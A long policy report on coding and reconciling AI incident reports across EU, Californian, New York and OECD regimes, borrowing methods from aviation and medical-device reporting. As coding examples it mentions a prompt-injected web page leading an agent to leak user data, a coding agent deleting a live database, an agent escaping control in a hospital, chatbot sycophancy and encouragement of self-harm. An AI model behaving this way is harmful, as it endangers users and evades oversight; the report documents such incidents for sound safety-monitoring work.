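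Aviation's records have large gaps, despite decades of practice and a treaty obligation to report. ICAO holds more than 45,000 records, but a "high number" of countries do not fully comply with its reporting rules, according to ICAO's *Introduction to ECCAIRS 2* (2026). Countries can file their reports through ICAO's system for free, but a national database of their own costs €10,000 to €183,000 a year.

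Maintaining ICAO's database has also been a problem. In 2020, ICAO officials raised concerns about low reporting and unvalidated information from the media. They also lacked the staff to enter all the reports that countries sent. ICAO's *Progress Report on the Accident/Incident Data Reporting (ADREP) System* (2021) records that they added more than 200 entries to bring the database up to date. ICAO asked countries three times to lend it staff for the work, but none offered.

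Causes are especially likely to be missing, since they depend on investigations that many countries do not finish or publish:

| Source | Cases | Share with a completed investigation or final report |
|---|---|---|
| The airline association IATA | 269 accidents, 2018–2023 | 57% |
| Flight Safety Foundation data in IFATCA's *Joint Position Paper* | 448 accidents and serious incidents, 2018–2022 | 36% |

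Part of the gap may arise because the second group of cases, unlike the first, includes serious incidents and unscheduled flights. Either way, a large share of records has no final report that could be used to code the causes. An analyst who counted causes only in completed cases would be studying the countries that finish their investigations, and their accidents may not be typical.

Some organisations also keep their own categories. Australia's investigators use a simpler, three-level scheme modelled on ADREP because they believe simple coding greatly improves data quality (ATSB's *Occurrence category taxonomy and terminology*). IATA has its own list of flight phases, which can be mapped to ADREP's. Aviation therefore still needs crosswalks, but they are much easier to build between lists that share a model.

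Published tests of how often two coders choose the same ADREP codes are hard to find, so it is difficult to know whether people can use four levels of events reliably. Krastins warned that without standard rules, the coding of an occurrence would depend heavily on who entered it. ICAO has a study group that reviews the class and category of the previous year's accidents involving large aeroplanes. According to ICAO's *Updates on Annex 13 and DOC 9756 Amendments*, the group includes about 17 countries, eight partner organisations, eight manufacturers and ICAO staff. Such a review can correct the main statistics, but it would be too expensive for every minor report.

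"Unknown" has several meanings in aviation coding. Krastins reserved it for information that someone had looked for and could not obtain, and wanted coders to leave a field blank while work remained. CICTT's "unknown" category also includes cases where more information is coming. The Network of Analysts tells coders to enter "unknown" for an aircraft's serial number if the reporter does not know it, even if someone else might. The Network prefers "not reported" for a missing location.

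### Separate lists for medical devices

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), whose members include the authorities of the United States, the EU and Japan, maintains a terminology for medical device reports. The terminology has seven lists, each identified by a letter. The table applies them, again in simplified wording, to an invented case in which software makes an insulin pump deliver too much insulin.

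| List | What it covers | Code for the insulin pump |
|---|---|---|
| A | Problem with the device, as someone observed it | Too much insulin delivered |
| B | Type of investigation | Test of the actual pump |
| C | Findings of the investigation | Software fault |
| D | Conclusion about the cause | Design of the device |
| E | Signs, symptoms and conditions in the patient | Low blood sugar |
| F | Impact on the patient's health | Stay in hospital |
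| G | Component involved | Software |

People can choose a code from List A without knowing the cause. The patient or hospital can observe that the pump delivered too much, while the manufacturer needs to examine the pump before choosing codes from C and D. Separating the symptoms in E from the impact in F also helps, because low blood sugar may need only a snack or may be fatal.

The codes have up to three levels, with two digits for each. A0401 is a break in a device, and it belongs to the broader group A04, which covers problems with the integrity of the material. An analyst can therefore move to a broader code by removing the last two digits.

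The lists also have separate codes for different kinds of missing answer. A manufacturer can report that the results of an investigation are pending, that it found no problem with the device, or that it could not establish the cause. These codes are clearer than aviation's "unknown", and authorities can use them to see which cases to follow up. Maintainers can use another code, "no appropriate term available", to find where the terminology may need a new entry.

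Since January 2020, the EU's incident report form for manufacturers has required IMDRF codes. The FDA instead kept its own numeric codes and published tables that pair them with the IMDRF's. For example, a break is 1069 in the FDA's system and A0401 in the IMDRF's, so software can convert one into the other without a person reading the report. Keeping the FDA codes spares companies and the regulator from replacing every code in their systems, but someone has to update the tables whenever either list changes.

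Article 73 of the AI Act leaves injuries from AI medical devices to the device regulators, so an analyst who wants to include those injuries in a count of AI incidents will have to recode them from the IMDRF's lists. The code for a software problem would not be enough to find them, since most medical software faults have nothing to do with AI.

### Coding before the cause is known

Coding events, causes and consequences separately lets authorities begin coding long before an investigation ends. Aviation's reporting schedule depends on this. The first notification of an accident has 13 items, including the aircraft, date, place, number of deaths and a description of the accident, but not the cause (ICAO's *E2 & Annex 13 Reporting* (2026)). For larger aircraft, investigators send a preliminary report within 30 days and a full data report after the investigation.

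The same method would work for the earlier example of an AI agent that escapes control in a hospital. The coder could enter the death and the escape immediately, mark the cause as pending, and later change only that code. If the only codes combined effect and cause, such as "death due to faulty access controls", the coder would have to guess the cause or wait until it was known.

When someone revises a code, the database should keep the earlier code and its date. Otherwise, an analyst might think the developer knew the cause from the start and failed to act on it.

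Separate lists can lose the connections between codes. For example, an AI system might give a patient the wrong dose because of a calculation error and also leak the patient's records because of weak security. The report would then have two causes and two harms, an injury and a breach of privacy. If these four codes were in unlinked fields, nobody could tell from them which cause led to which harm. ADREP avoids this by attaching factors to individual events, but this takes the coder much more work. An AI database could use simple lists for most reports and full sequences only for the most serious ones.

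### Where AI lacks what aviation has

Aviation investigators code causes from evidence that AI authorities often will not have. Countries appoint investigators who are independent of the airline and the manufacturer, and large aircraft carry recorders that log standard measurements and the pilots' voices. Under the AI Act, the provider investigates its own system after a serious incident. Its findings depend on the logs it chose or had to keep, and a company that uses another firm's model may have no access to the model's internal records.

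Medical devices are a closer comparison, since manufacturers usually investigate their own products. But a manufacturer has a reason to prefer "user error" over "design fault", so an AI incident record should include who established the cause. Analysts can then separate companies' own conclusions from those of an authority or outside investigator.

AI also has no equivalent of the phases of flight. SKYbrary's *Flight Phase Taxonomy* has eight main phases, from standing to landing, and nearly every flight passes through most of them in the same order. An AI agent may work for weeks, start copies of itself and pursue several tasks at once. Authorities could record whether an incident happened during training, testing, internal use or public use, but these stages overlap because developers often keep testing and retraining a system while the public uses it. For agents, authorities can order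 events more reliably by the time of each logged action.

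## Choosing code lists for harm, cause and system

Researchers have built several taxonomies for AI incidents, many while sorting the news reports in the AI Incident Database. Each covers a different aspect of an incident, so the common record can use harm codes from one and cause codes from another.

### Types of harm

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, developed its AI Harm Framework after annotating about 100 incidents over a year. Hoffmann and Frase (2023), in *Adding Structure to AI Harm*, divide harm into two groups:

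- *Tangible* harm is observable and verifiable. It includes injury and death, financial loss, and damage to property, infrastructure or the environment.
- *Intangible* harm includes hateful or misleading content, unequal treatment of groups, loss of privacy, and violations of rights or democratic norms.

CSET separates tangible from intangible harm because people agree more readily about tangible harm. Its annotators identified deaths most consistently and disagreed more often about intangible harm. In one case, a Scottish football club's AI camera kept following a referee's bald head instead of the ball. Some people would call the result disappointment, and others would call it emotional distress. The EU requires reports of breaches of fundamental rights, so authorities should expect similar disagreements about those.

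CSET counts an incident as AI harm only if the harm would not have occurred without the system's behaviour. This excludes a driverless train's 2017 collision with a wall in Delhi, because staff had failed to apply the brakes after a maintenance check. The rule can change incident counts considerably. In the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts*, 6 of the 15 annotated incidents in education met CSET's definition of AI harm, compared with 14 of the 16 in law enforcement.

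The framework also has codes for events without harm. If a self-driving car runs a red light and hits a pedestrian, the event is coded as a *harm event*. If the pedestrian jumps out of the way, it is a *near miss*. If the road is empty, it is a *harm issue*, because the same fault could injure someone later. The OECD's "hazard" covers both near misses and harm issues. CSET did not make these distinctions for intangible harm, since news reports rarely had enough detail.

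The domain taxonomy of the MIT AI Risk Repository, a collection of risks from earlier frameworks, is broader. A language model has used it to code 988 incidents, according to the AI Incident Database's *MIT* page:

| Domain | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Malicious actors and misuse | 283 |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 261 |
| Discrimination and toxicity | 219 |
| Misinformation | 109 |
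| Privacy and security | 76 |
| Human-computer interaction, and socioeconomic and environmental harms | about 40 in the two domains together |

Sidhu and colleagues group this list with the harm taxonomies, but its two largest domains describe causes. If a dosing assistant's error put a patient in hospital, the incident would probably go under "lack of capability or robustness", a subdomain of system failures. It would get the same code if a nurse had caught the error, so the code wouldn't show whether the patient was hurt.

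The domains are more useful for following trends. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Incident Timeline* finds that fraud, scams and targeted manipulation made up a growing share of incidents each year from 2021 to 2025, while the share from lack of capability fell. Some of this change may reflect what journalists chose to cover. The repository codes harm separately, on a severity scale with 13 categories.

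### Causes

MIT's causal taxonomy has three fields, which the same language model filled in:

| Field | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Who or what caused it | AI 699, human 281, other 8 |
| Intent | Unintentional 560, intentional 416, other 12 |
| Timing | After deployment 958, before deployment 22, other 8 |

About 97% of these incidents happened after deployment, so the timing field separates very few of them. Journalists rarely see failures inside a laboratory. The field should be more useful for developers' own reports, which can cover internal use. None of the three fields records whether harm occurred, because MIT wrote them to describe risks.

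The Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy (GMF) is more technical. Pittaras and McGregor (2022), in *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, have coders work in three steps:

1. Enter the system's goal, such as translation, which the news report usually makes clear.
2. Look up past incidents with the same goal, and use them and expert knowledge to infer the method, such as a particular kind of neural network.
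3. Infer the technical cause in the same way, such as training data that represents some groups poorly.

The coder marks each code as "known" (almost certain) or "potential" (probable) and attaches the passages that support it. Pittaras and McGregor first applied GMF to 41 incidents. They assigned an average of 3.78 causes per incident, and 51% of all labels were "potential".

The AI Incident Database has since added many more GMF codes. The most common known cause is "generalisation failure", which means that a system performs badly on cases unlike its training data. Its *GMF* page lists this cause as known in 68 incidents and potential in 24, so about a quarter of the combined total of 92 would be informed guesses.

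Looking up past incidents helps coders when a report gives little detail, but it can also spread mistakes. If coders wrongly blame biased data for the first few face recognition failures, later coders have a reason to do the same. GMF also has no codes for harm, so a near miss and a fatal accident with the same fault get the same codes.

The codes for methods can become outdated too. Sidhu and colleagues point out that most incidents would now fall under "other" in a list of technologies that predates the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots.

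A shorter list of causes comes from Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, which identifies six:

| Mechanism | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Harm by design | The developer built the system to do harm |
| Misuse | A user did harm with it, against the developer's intentions |
| Attack | A cyberattack changed what the system did |
| AI failure | The system made an error, malfunctioned or was biased |
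| Failure of human oversight | People and the system failed as a team |
| Integration harm | Using the system in a particular setting had harmful side effects |

Starbucks' scheduling software, for example, caused integration harm. It matched staffing to expected customer numbers, as intended, but left workers with unpredictable hours and pay.

Hoffmann applied the list to a random sample of 200 incidents and found AI failures in 89, more than any other mechanism. In 48 incidents, outsiders could not tell harm by design from misuse because they did not know which model was involved. A developer's report could often settle this. An incident can also have several mechanisms, so coders need to be able to enter more than one.

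For AI agents, which carry out tasks with tools such as browsers and code editors, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, propose three kinds of causal factor:

- *System factors* come from development: training data and feedback, learning methods, standing instructions, and the software around the model.
- *Contextual factors* come from the situation: the task, the available tools and the information the agent receives.
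- *Cognitive errors* are failures to observe, understand, decide or act correctly.

Suppose an agent reads a web page with hidden malicious instructions and sends its user's private data to a stranger. The system factor could be poor input filtering, the contextual factor could be the malicious page, and the cognitive error could be that the agent mistook the page's text for the user's instructions. The developer could improve the filter, and the company running the agent could block the page.

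Identifying these factors requires activity logs, system documentation and details of the agent's tools. California's short form requires none of these, so the factors are better suited to a final report after an investigation. Even the developer may not be certain of the cause. When an update made ChatGPT excessively flattering in April 2025, OpenAI could say only that several changes that had each looked beneficial might have combined to cause the problem.

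Ezell and colleagues illustrate their factors with individual cases like this one rather than a coded dataset, so it is unclear how often each factor occurs. The factors can explain both hazards and incidents.

### Failures of AI agents

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) codes 487 public records of events involving AI agents and similar systems, and separates real harm from demonstrations that harm is possible. In July 2025, a coding agent on the platform Replit reportedly deleted a company's live database, which is real harm. A month earlier, researchers had shown that a crafted email could make Microsoft's Copilot leak data. The registry codes this as a demonstration because no customer is known to have suffered.

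| How the event became public | Records | With real harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in the wild | 110 | 92 |
| Failure without an attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Vulnerability disclosed responsibly | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

Overall, 38% of the records involve real harm, but this figure depends heavily on who publishes. If security researchers disclosed twice as many vulnerabilities next year, the percentage would fall even if agents were no safer.

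Another field records the AI's role. An agent acted in 380 records, the AI was the target in 69, a person acted on the AI's output in 36, and a researcher only prompted a response in the remaining two. The registry codes autonomy as the highest level the system showed during the event, regardless of how the product was advertised, which is a good rule for the separate autonomy field.

The registry's other lists work less well. It has 12 codes for the kind of system and eight for what triggered the event, but 113 triggers (23%) were coded as "other". The level of tool access is unknown in every record. The registry also leaves out systems that only rank or select people, such as hiring software, so it cannot supply a general list for AI incidents. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge a conflict of interest, because their employer sells security products for agents.

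### Deciding which events to count

Even well-coded reports can give a misleading total if nobody has specified what to count. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) offers a template for this called SORT (subject, opportunity, risk event and timeframe). In one example, the subject is conversations between Americans and chatbots, and the opportunity is a user seeking support for suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The risk event is the chatbot encouraging those thoughts or self-harm, or failing to discourage them, and the timeframe is a calendar year. The event counts whether or not the user comes to harm.

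The answers for 2024 and 2025 depend on the measure:

| Measure | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 |
| Estimated conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Estimated conversations in which users sought this support | 4 million | 12 million |

The number of entries rose sixfold and the number of harmful responses rose by about two-thirds, but the share of these conversations with a harmful response fell from 60% to 33%. The estimates rely mostly on OpenAI's figures, extended to other companies' chatbots. Mengesha and colleagues have only medium confidence in the estimates, and they recommend giving none when the plausible range is too wide.

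Two of the 12 entries for 2025 summarised large numbers of conversations, which brought the total in those entries to between 10,014 and 110,025. A shared database therefore needs to mark reports that combine many cases.

### Vocabularies that software can read

An *ontology* is a vocabulary that defines how its terms relate to each other, in a form that software can process. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues, 2026) presents two. The AI Risk Ontology (AIRO) gives a structure for describing an AI system's use and its risks. The Vocabulary of AI Risks (VAIR) supplies the terms, which come from the AI Act and international standards. Both are now part of the Data Privacy Vocabulary, which a community group of the web standards body W3C maintains.

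A company could use a vocabulary like this in both its risk assessment and a later incident report, so that software could check whether the company had foreseen the problem. The other taxonomies are less convenient because MIT distributes its categories as spreadsheets and CSET's schema is not in a formal language.

However, Golpayegani and colleagues designed AIRO and VAIR for risk management and technical documentation, not for counting incidents, which limits their use as code lists. The terms describe what could go wrong, so they suit events that caused no harm. But they cover AI systems, not general-purpose models, so reports about frontier models would need more terms. An authority could use the same format to publish its own shorter list.

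### One taxonomy or several

The AI Incident Database hosts the CSET, GMF and MIT taxonomies side by side. *The First Taxonomy of AI Incidents* explains that the database does not offer one authoritative account because reasonable people can have good grounds for classifying an incident differently. Sidhu and colleagues also think several taxonomies can be useful, since they cover different aspects of an incident. They worry more about conflicting definitions, which determine what companies must report.

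Agarwal and Nene (2025) argue for a single standard in *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure*. They found that the AI Incident Database had no field for the affected sector and that the AIAAIC Repository had no field for the people harmed. Combining the two databases on either point would therefore require going back to the sources. Yet they also propose a separate taxonomy for telecommunications and energy, because a general one might miss important details in those sectors.

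Reports coded under different taxonomies can still be combined if every report also has codes from one shared list. Without such a list, an analyst with GMF codes from one country and CSET codes from another cannot put them in the same table. An authority that disagrees with a shared code can still add its own beside it. Hoffmann and Frase similarly suggest that organisations adapt a common core and document their changes so that others can map the results back to it.

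The shared list must also take little work to apply. CSET annotated nearly 300 incidents between June 2022 and June 2024 and then stopped. The AI Incident Database had more than 1,200 incidents by October 2025, so a count based on CSET's codes would miss most of them. As a proof of concept, *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) used a language model to code the whole database with MIT's taxonomies and a severity scale based on CSET's.

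### Few broad codes or many narrow ones

Suppose an authority receives 12 reports in a year. *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (McGregor, 2026) sorts incidents into three classes: accidents, security incidents in which the AI is the target, and misuse. That would give an average of four reports per class. The AI Incident Database's version of MIT's domain taxonomy has 23 subdomains, so at least 11 would be empty and most of the others would probably have one report each. If one of them had two reports the following year, the increase would mean very little.

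But broad codes can hide important differences. Under McGregor's classes, the theft of a frontier model and a prank on a shop's chatbot could both count as security incidents. It may also be impossible to add the detail later if the original report was only a few sentences long.

The drug safety results suggest that the best compromise is to store narrow codes but publish only broad totals while there are few reports. The Agent Incident Registry does something similar: it keeps its detailed descriptions of triggers and sorts them into eight families using fixed rules. If the families prove unhelpful, its maintainers can change the rules without rereading every source.

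### A minimum set of facets

Six facets would be enough for a first shared list:

| Facet | Broad codes | Reason to include it |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Harm; near miss; other hazard | Some laws require reports of events without harm and others do not |
| Type of harm | The OECD's seven codes | They cover the outcomes that the laws name |
| Event | Error; loss of control; deception of the developer; theft or alteration of a model; normal operation | An escaped agent should not look like an ordinary error |
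| Cause | Hoffmann's six mechanisms, each marked "known" or "potential" | Different causes need action by different people |
| System | Chatbot; agent; decision system; content generator; robot or vehicle | Similar products may share a weakness |
| Stage | Test or research; internal use; public use | The public may never hear of failures inside a company |

This makes 29 broad codes, few enough to print on one page. Discrimination should have a narrower code under human rights, because EU reports may include it and a general rights code would not show it separately. The causal factors of Ezell and colleagues can serve as narrower codes for the causes of agent incidents. It is better to leave out GMF's methods, since they are hard to establish and go out of date.

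The event and its cause need separate codes because an agent can escape control after an attack or through its own error. Outcome and stage also need separate codes because research can cause real harm. In one research demonstration in the Agent Incident Registry, code controlled by the researchers ran on the machines of 16 people who had not consented.

Some incidents will fit none of these codes. Suppose two companies' agents each follow their instructions correctly, but together they lock a hospital out of its records. The code "normal operation" would be accurate for each agent but wouldn't show that their interaction caused the lockout.

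Every list should therefore include "no suitable code", as the medical device lists do, and coders who choose it should add a short label, such as "conflict between agents". MIT's "other" is a poor substitute because it combines cases that fit neither of the main categories with cases that are unclear. Maintainers can use the labels to spot several reports of the same new problem, create a code for it and find the earlier cases to recode.

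## Building the crosswalk step by step

A crosswalk has to match both the fields on a form and the answers in them. A *field map* shows where each answer goes in the common record, for example from the EU's "date of incident" to the OECD's "date of first known occurrence". A *value map* converts the answers themselves, for example from "death" to "physical harm". The work goes in this order:

1. Copy the original text and codes into the record unchanged.
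2. Enter the legal trigger in its own field.
3. Match the fields, then the values.
4. Label each link with how close it is, who made it, why, and for which versions.
5. Write rules for codes with several possible matches and for missing answers.
6. Calculate how much the conversion loses, and repair the worst links.

### Keep the original and the legal trigger

The common record should hold the reporter's words and codes exactly as filed, with any translation beside them. The draft EU form for high-risk systems, *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025), has a single narrative field for what went wrong, the effects and the likely causality. If a coder replaced that text with "direct cause", nobody could later check the choice. The record should also keep follow-up and amended reports alongside the first version instead of overwriting it.

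The trigger needs its own field because several triggers can lead to the same harm code. On the draft EU form, the provider picks from eight classes of serious incident. Seven correspond to the lettered outcomes in Article 3(49). The form splits (a) into death and harm to health, (b) into disruption of the management of critical infrastructure and disruption of its operation, and (d) into harm to property and harm to the environment.

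The eighth class, "all other reportable incidents", has no letter, so the coder has to find the trigger in the narrative. Unlike American state reports, reports about general-purpose models are not required to state the trigger, so the coder has to infer it from the harm described. If an event meets several triggers, the record should include them all.

### Label how close each match is

An unlabeled link between two codes does not show how well they match. *SKOS Simple Knowledge Organization System Reference* (Miles and Bechhofer, 2009), published by the web standards body W3C, defines five relations for matching terms from different lists. SKOS has no relation for the absence of a match, so the table adds "none".

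| Relation | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | The two are interchangeable for nearly all purposes | California's deception trigger and New York's |
| Close | The two are interchangeable for some purposes | The date on a California report and the OECD's "date of first known occurrence" |
| Broader | The target covers more than the source | EU "death" to OECD "physical" |
| Narrower | The target covers less than the source | EU start and end dates to the OECD's single date |
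| Related | The two overlap or are connected, but neither contains the other | California's "reasons the incident qualifies" and OECD "severity" |
| None | The target scheme has nothing suitable | EU "type of report" |

SKOS relations are meant for terms, but they work well enough for fields too. In AI policy, Golpayegani and colleagues describe an ontology that already uses these relations to match ethical principles from different guidelines.

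Analysts can safely chain only exact matches. Because the three American states share a definition, a code that matches one state's trigger exactly also matches the other two. In a chain of close matches, small differences can add up until the first and last codes have little in common.

A shared name is weak evidence that two categories match exactly. California uses "critical safety incident" in two laws. Under the law on developers' reports, a theft of model weights counts only if the model is a frontier model and someone dies or suffers bodily injury. Labor Code section 1107, part of the state's whistleblower law, applies the term to foundation models in general and includes thefts that damage property. The state may pass on reports from both developers and employees, so an analyst who matched them by name would mix two definitions.

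The label alone does not explain why someone chose it. Matentzoglu, Balhoff and colleagues (2022) proposed a format for such details in *A Simple Standard for Sharing Ontological Mappings (SSSOM)*. An SSSOM file is a spreadsheet with one link per row. This is an invented row, turned on its side and with simplified column names:

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Source code | Death |
| Source version | Draft EU form 1.0.0 |
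| Relation | Broader |
| Target code | Physical |
| Target version | OECD framework, 2025 |
| Justification | Manual review |
| Author and date | Coder 2, 4 December 2026 |
| Comment | Enter the number of deaths in criterion 12 |

The crosswalk needs its version columns because a law can change under the same name. Golpayegani and colleagues worked through seven successive texts of the AI Act while they built their vocabulary. A bill on the New York State Senate's website repealed the first version of Article 44-B, which contained the RAISE Act, and put a new text under the same number. An undated link to "Article 44-B" could therefore refer to either version. The current version, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), has a section on rulemaking authority, so officials may be able to change details without a new act. When a text changes, the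 maintainer should add a row for the new version and keep the old row for older reports.

### The field-by-field table

The tables below match each report's fields to the OECD criteria and give each criterion's number. The relation describes the OECD field, so "broader" means it covers more than the original field.

**EU, high-risk systems (draft Article 73 form)**

| Element of the report | OECD criterion | Relation | What is lost |
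|---|---|---|---|
| Receiving authority, in the country of the incident | 6 country | Close | Whether the deployer's address stands in for an unknown location |
| Authority's reference number | | None | The link to the authority's file |
| Date of submission | | None | The time from event to report |
| Start and end of the incident | 5 date of first known occurrence | Narrower | The end date |
| Date and time of detection | | None | How long the failure went unnoticed |
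| Date the company knew the incident was reportable | | None | Evidence of whether the report was on time |
| Type of report and date of the next one | | None | Whether the findings are provisional |
| Class of serious incident | 11 harm type | Close | The difference between death and injury |
| Submitter: provider, deployer, representative or other | 4 submitter | Close | The deployer's role, which has no code of its own |
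| Provider's name and address | 9 organisation | Broader | Whether the company built the system or used it |
| Other authorities and laws involved | | None | The link to duplicate reports |
| System's name, model and software version | 8 name and version | Exact | Nothing, if the coder copies it all |
| EU database, serial and batch numbers | 8 name and version | Related | A reliable way to match products |
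| Intended purpose | 25 task | Related | The purpose itself, such as screening job applicants |
| Narrative | 2 description | Exact | Nothing |
| Estimated number of users affected | 12 amount of harm | Broader | Whether those affected were users or other people |
| Professional or other operator | | None | Who was operating the system |
| Person who first reported the problem | 4 submitter | Related | The difference between noticing and filing |
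| Corrective and preventive actions | 27 action taken | Close | The order of the actions |
| Preliminary findings and root cause | 3 relation to the incident | Related | The evidence and reasoning |
| Whether the risk assessment is still adequate | | None | The company's view of its own assessment |
| Reasons for finding an incident not reportable | | None | Why the case left the count |
| General comments | 29 additional information | Exact | Nothing |

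The OECD framework has no place for nine of these 23 elements. Most of the nine are administrative, but an analyst needs them to connect reports and judge how final each report is. The field for other authorities and laws is especially useful because a company that fills it in effectively points out a duplicate.

The Code's safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), lists nine required items for a report about a general-purpose model. Signatories provide the first seven in their initial report and the other two later.

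**EU, general-purpose models**

| Element of the report | OECD criterion | Relation | What is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start and end dates, or best approximations | 5 date of first known occurrence | Narrower | The end date, and whether the dates are estimates |
| Harm and the victims or affected group | 11 harm type, 12 amount, 14 stakeholders | Narrower | Groups without a code, such as patients |
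| Chain of events | 2 description | Broader | Nothing, if the coder copies the text |
| Model involved | 8 name and version | Broader | Whether the name is that of a model or of a product built on it |
| Description of the material on the model's involvement | 7 supporting material | Related | The difference between evidence and a description of it |
| Response, completed or planned | 27 action taken | Narrower | Plans that the company has not carried out |
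| Recommended action by the authorities | | None | The company's advice |
| Root cause, with inputs, outputs and failed safeguards | 3 relation, 22 link to the model, 28 steps to reproduce | Related | Which safeguard failed |
| Patterns from monitoring, such as data on near misses | | None | Earlier warnings |

One table can cover both California and New York. New York's law requires its reporting mechanism to include the same four items as California's, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* and a commentary from the insurance publisher IRMI. Summaries that list only three items leave out internal use.

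**California and New York**

| Element of the report | OECD criterion | Relation | What is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of the incident | 5 date of first known occurrence | Close | Little, though a single date may not be the start |
| Reasons the incident qualifies | 10 severity, 11 harm type | Related | The legal trigger |
| Short and plain statement | 2 description | Exact | Nothing |
| Whether the incident involved internal use | 18 business function, 20 breadth of deployment | Related | The internal use itself |

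These four items directly supply only one of the OECD's seven mandatory criteria, the description. The record should therefore show whether each value came from the reporter, the crosswalk or a coder's reading, so that users can exclude inferred values if they need firmer evidence.

### When one code has several possible matches

A provider that chooses "harm to a person's health" on the EU form may mean a broken leg or a psychological illness. The OECD has separate codes for physical and psychological harm, so the value map needs a rule:

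- If several target codes are true, enter them all and mark one as primary for totals.
- If only one is true, choose it from the verbatim text.
- If the text does not settle the matter, enter a broader code that covers the possibilities, or "unknown" if there is none. Never enter the most common code as a guess.

Hospitals in the United States faced this problem on a much larger scale in October 2015, when they moved from the ICD-9-CM classification, with about 14,000 diagnosis codes, to ICD-10-CM, with about 69,000. The government had published maps in both directions. In *The discriminatory cost of ICD-10-CM transition between clinical specialties*, Boyd, Li and colleagues (2013) drew each code as a point and each mapping as an arrow, then sorted the patterns. Some codes had a single equivalent, while others split into narrower codes or merged into a broader one. But 36% were "convoluted",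 meaning that several old codes and several new ones shared overlapping links, and the map in one direction did not reverse the map in the other.

The tangles affected 5% of codes in haematology but 60% in obstetrics and in injuries. Boyd and colleagues also examined 24,008 visits to 217 emergency departments and found that convoluted diagnoses accounted for 27% of the costs. A crosswalk can therefore have a high overall success rate even if most of its links are unreliable for one specialty, or for one type of AI incident.

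A convoluted link is a reason to check a code, but does not prove that the conversion will fail. *The Transition to ICD-10-CM* (Caskey, Zaman and colleagues, 2014) examined 2,708 codes used by paediatricians. It found that 26% of them were convoluted, and that these accounted for 16% of payments from Illinois's Medicaid programme. The team then reviewed 636 convoluted or expensive codes for accuracy. Those with lost information, overlapping categories or inconsistencies accounted for 8% of payments.

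Even the short AI lists have many-to-many links. EU "harm to health" maps to both "physical" and "psychological", while EU "death" also maps to "physical". Nobody can reverse that map without more information, so an authority that wants to convert records back to the EU format needs a separate map. But with eight EU classes and seven OECD harm types, one person can review every link in an afternoon.

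### Five kinds of missing answer

Instead of empty cells, the common record should use these codes:

| Code | When to use it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Not asked | The form has no such question, and the text gives no answer | The number of victims in a California report |
| Unknown | The reporter had to answer but could not find out | The place where a stolen model went |
| Not yet known | The investigation is still open | The root cause in a first report about a general-purpose model |
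| Does not apply | The question makes no sense for this event | The serial number of an online chatbot |
| Withheld | The reporter has removed the answer | A detail that another law keeps confidential |

Software can enter "not asked" because this code depends only on the regime and the version of the form. If the narrative contains the answer, the coder replaces "not asked" with that answer. The other four codes usually need a statement from the reporter or a person's judgement. The Code of Practice makes "not yet known" easier to enter because signatories must record which required information they do not have yet. It also lets them redact what other EU laws prevent them from sharing, so "withheld" should have its own code.

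Suppose an analyst has ten reports and wants to know how many incidents affected children. Two reports are coded "yes", three "no", one "unknown" and four "not asked". The correct figure is two out of the five reports with a yes-or-no answer, or 40%. If a spreadsheet treated the missing answers as "no", the figure would fall to 20%. The true number for all ten could be anywhere from two to seven.

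### "Discovered", "determined" and "became aware"

The dates that start each law's reporting period mark different moments, so they are not interchangeable. The laws also don't require reports to include most of these dates.

| Regime | The period starts when the company... | Is that date a required item? |
|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk systems | becomes aware of the serious incident | The draft form has a similar date |
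| EU, general-purpose models | becomes aware that its model was involved | No |
| California | discovers the incident | No |
| New York | determines that the incident occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe it did | No |

IRMI's account of New York's law includes the second starting point, reasonable belief, which many summaries omit. Suppose an AI agent injures someone on 1 June and the developer's monitoring system raises an alarm on 3 June. By 5 June the engineers have enough evidence for a reasonable belief that a critical safety incident occurred, and on 10 June the company's lawyers confirm it. A cautious developer would report to New York by 8 June, 72 hours after reaching that belief, but one that waited for its lawyers might think it had until 13 June.

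A single field called "date aware" could hold 3, 5 or 10 June, so differences in average delay would partly reflect differences in legal wording. The common record should pair the date with a code for what it marks: detection, reasonable belief, formal determination, knowledge of the model's role, or knowledge that the incident was reportable. The draft EU form uses the last of these as its field label, so the date entered may be later than the date the company learned of the incident.

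If a report doesn't give the date the company learned of the incident, the coder should enter "not asked". The coder should not calculate it from the filing date and the deadline, because that assumes the company reported on the last day allowed. Analysts can still compare the time from incident to filing across all four regimes, but that includes the time before anyone noticed the incident.

### Harm and the risk of harm

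The trigger often determines whether a report describes actual harm, so the crosswalk can supply a default for the outcome field:

| Trigger | Default outcome |
|---|---|
| Article 73, outcomes (a) to (d) | Harm |
| General-purpose model, cybersecurity breach | None: read the text |
| General-purpose model, all other triggers | Harm |
| State laws, triggers 1 to 3 | Harm |
| State laws, trigger 4 (deception) | None: read the text |

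The wording of a trigger can be misleading. The second state trigger contains the phrase "catastrophic risk" but applies only once the risk has caused harm. The fourth applies whether or not harm has occurred.

In the Code of Practice, a "near miss" is a situation in which a *serious* incident could have happened but did not. If a chatbot's bad advice could have killed someone but only gave them a mild stomach ache, the event could be a near miss under the Code, but it is harm in the common record because someone was ill. The two terms are therefore a close match at best, and any near misses in a company's monitoring data need checking for minor harm.

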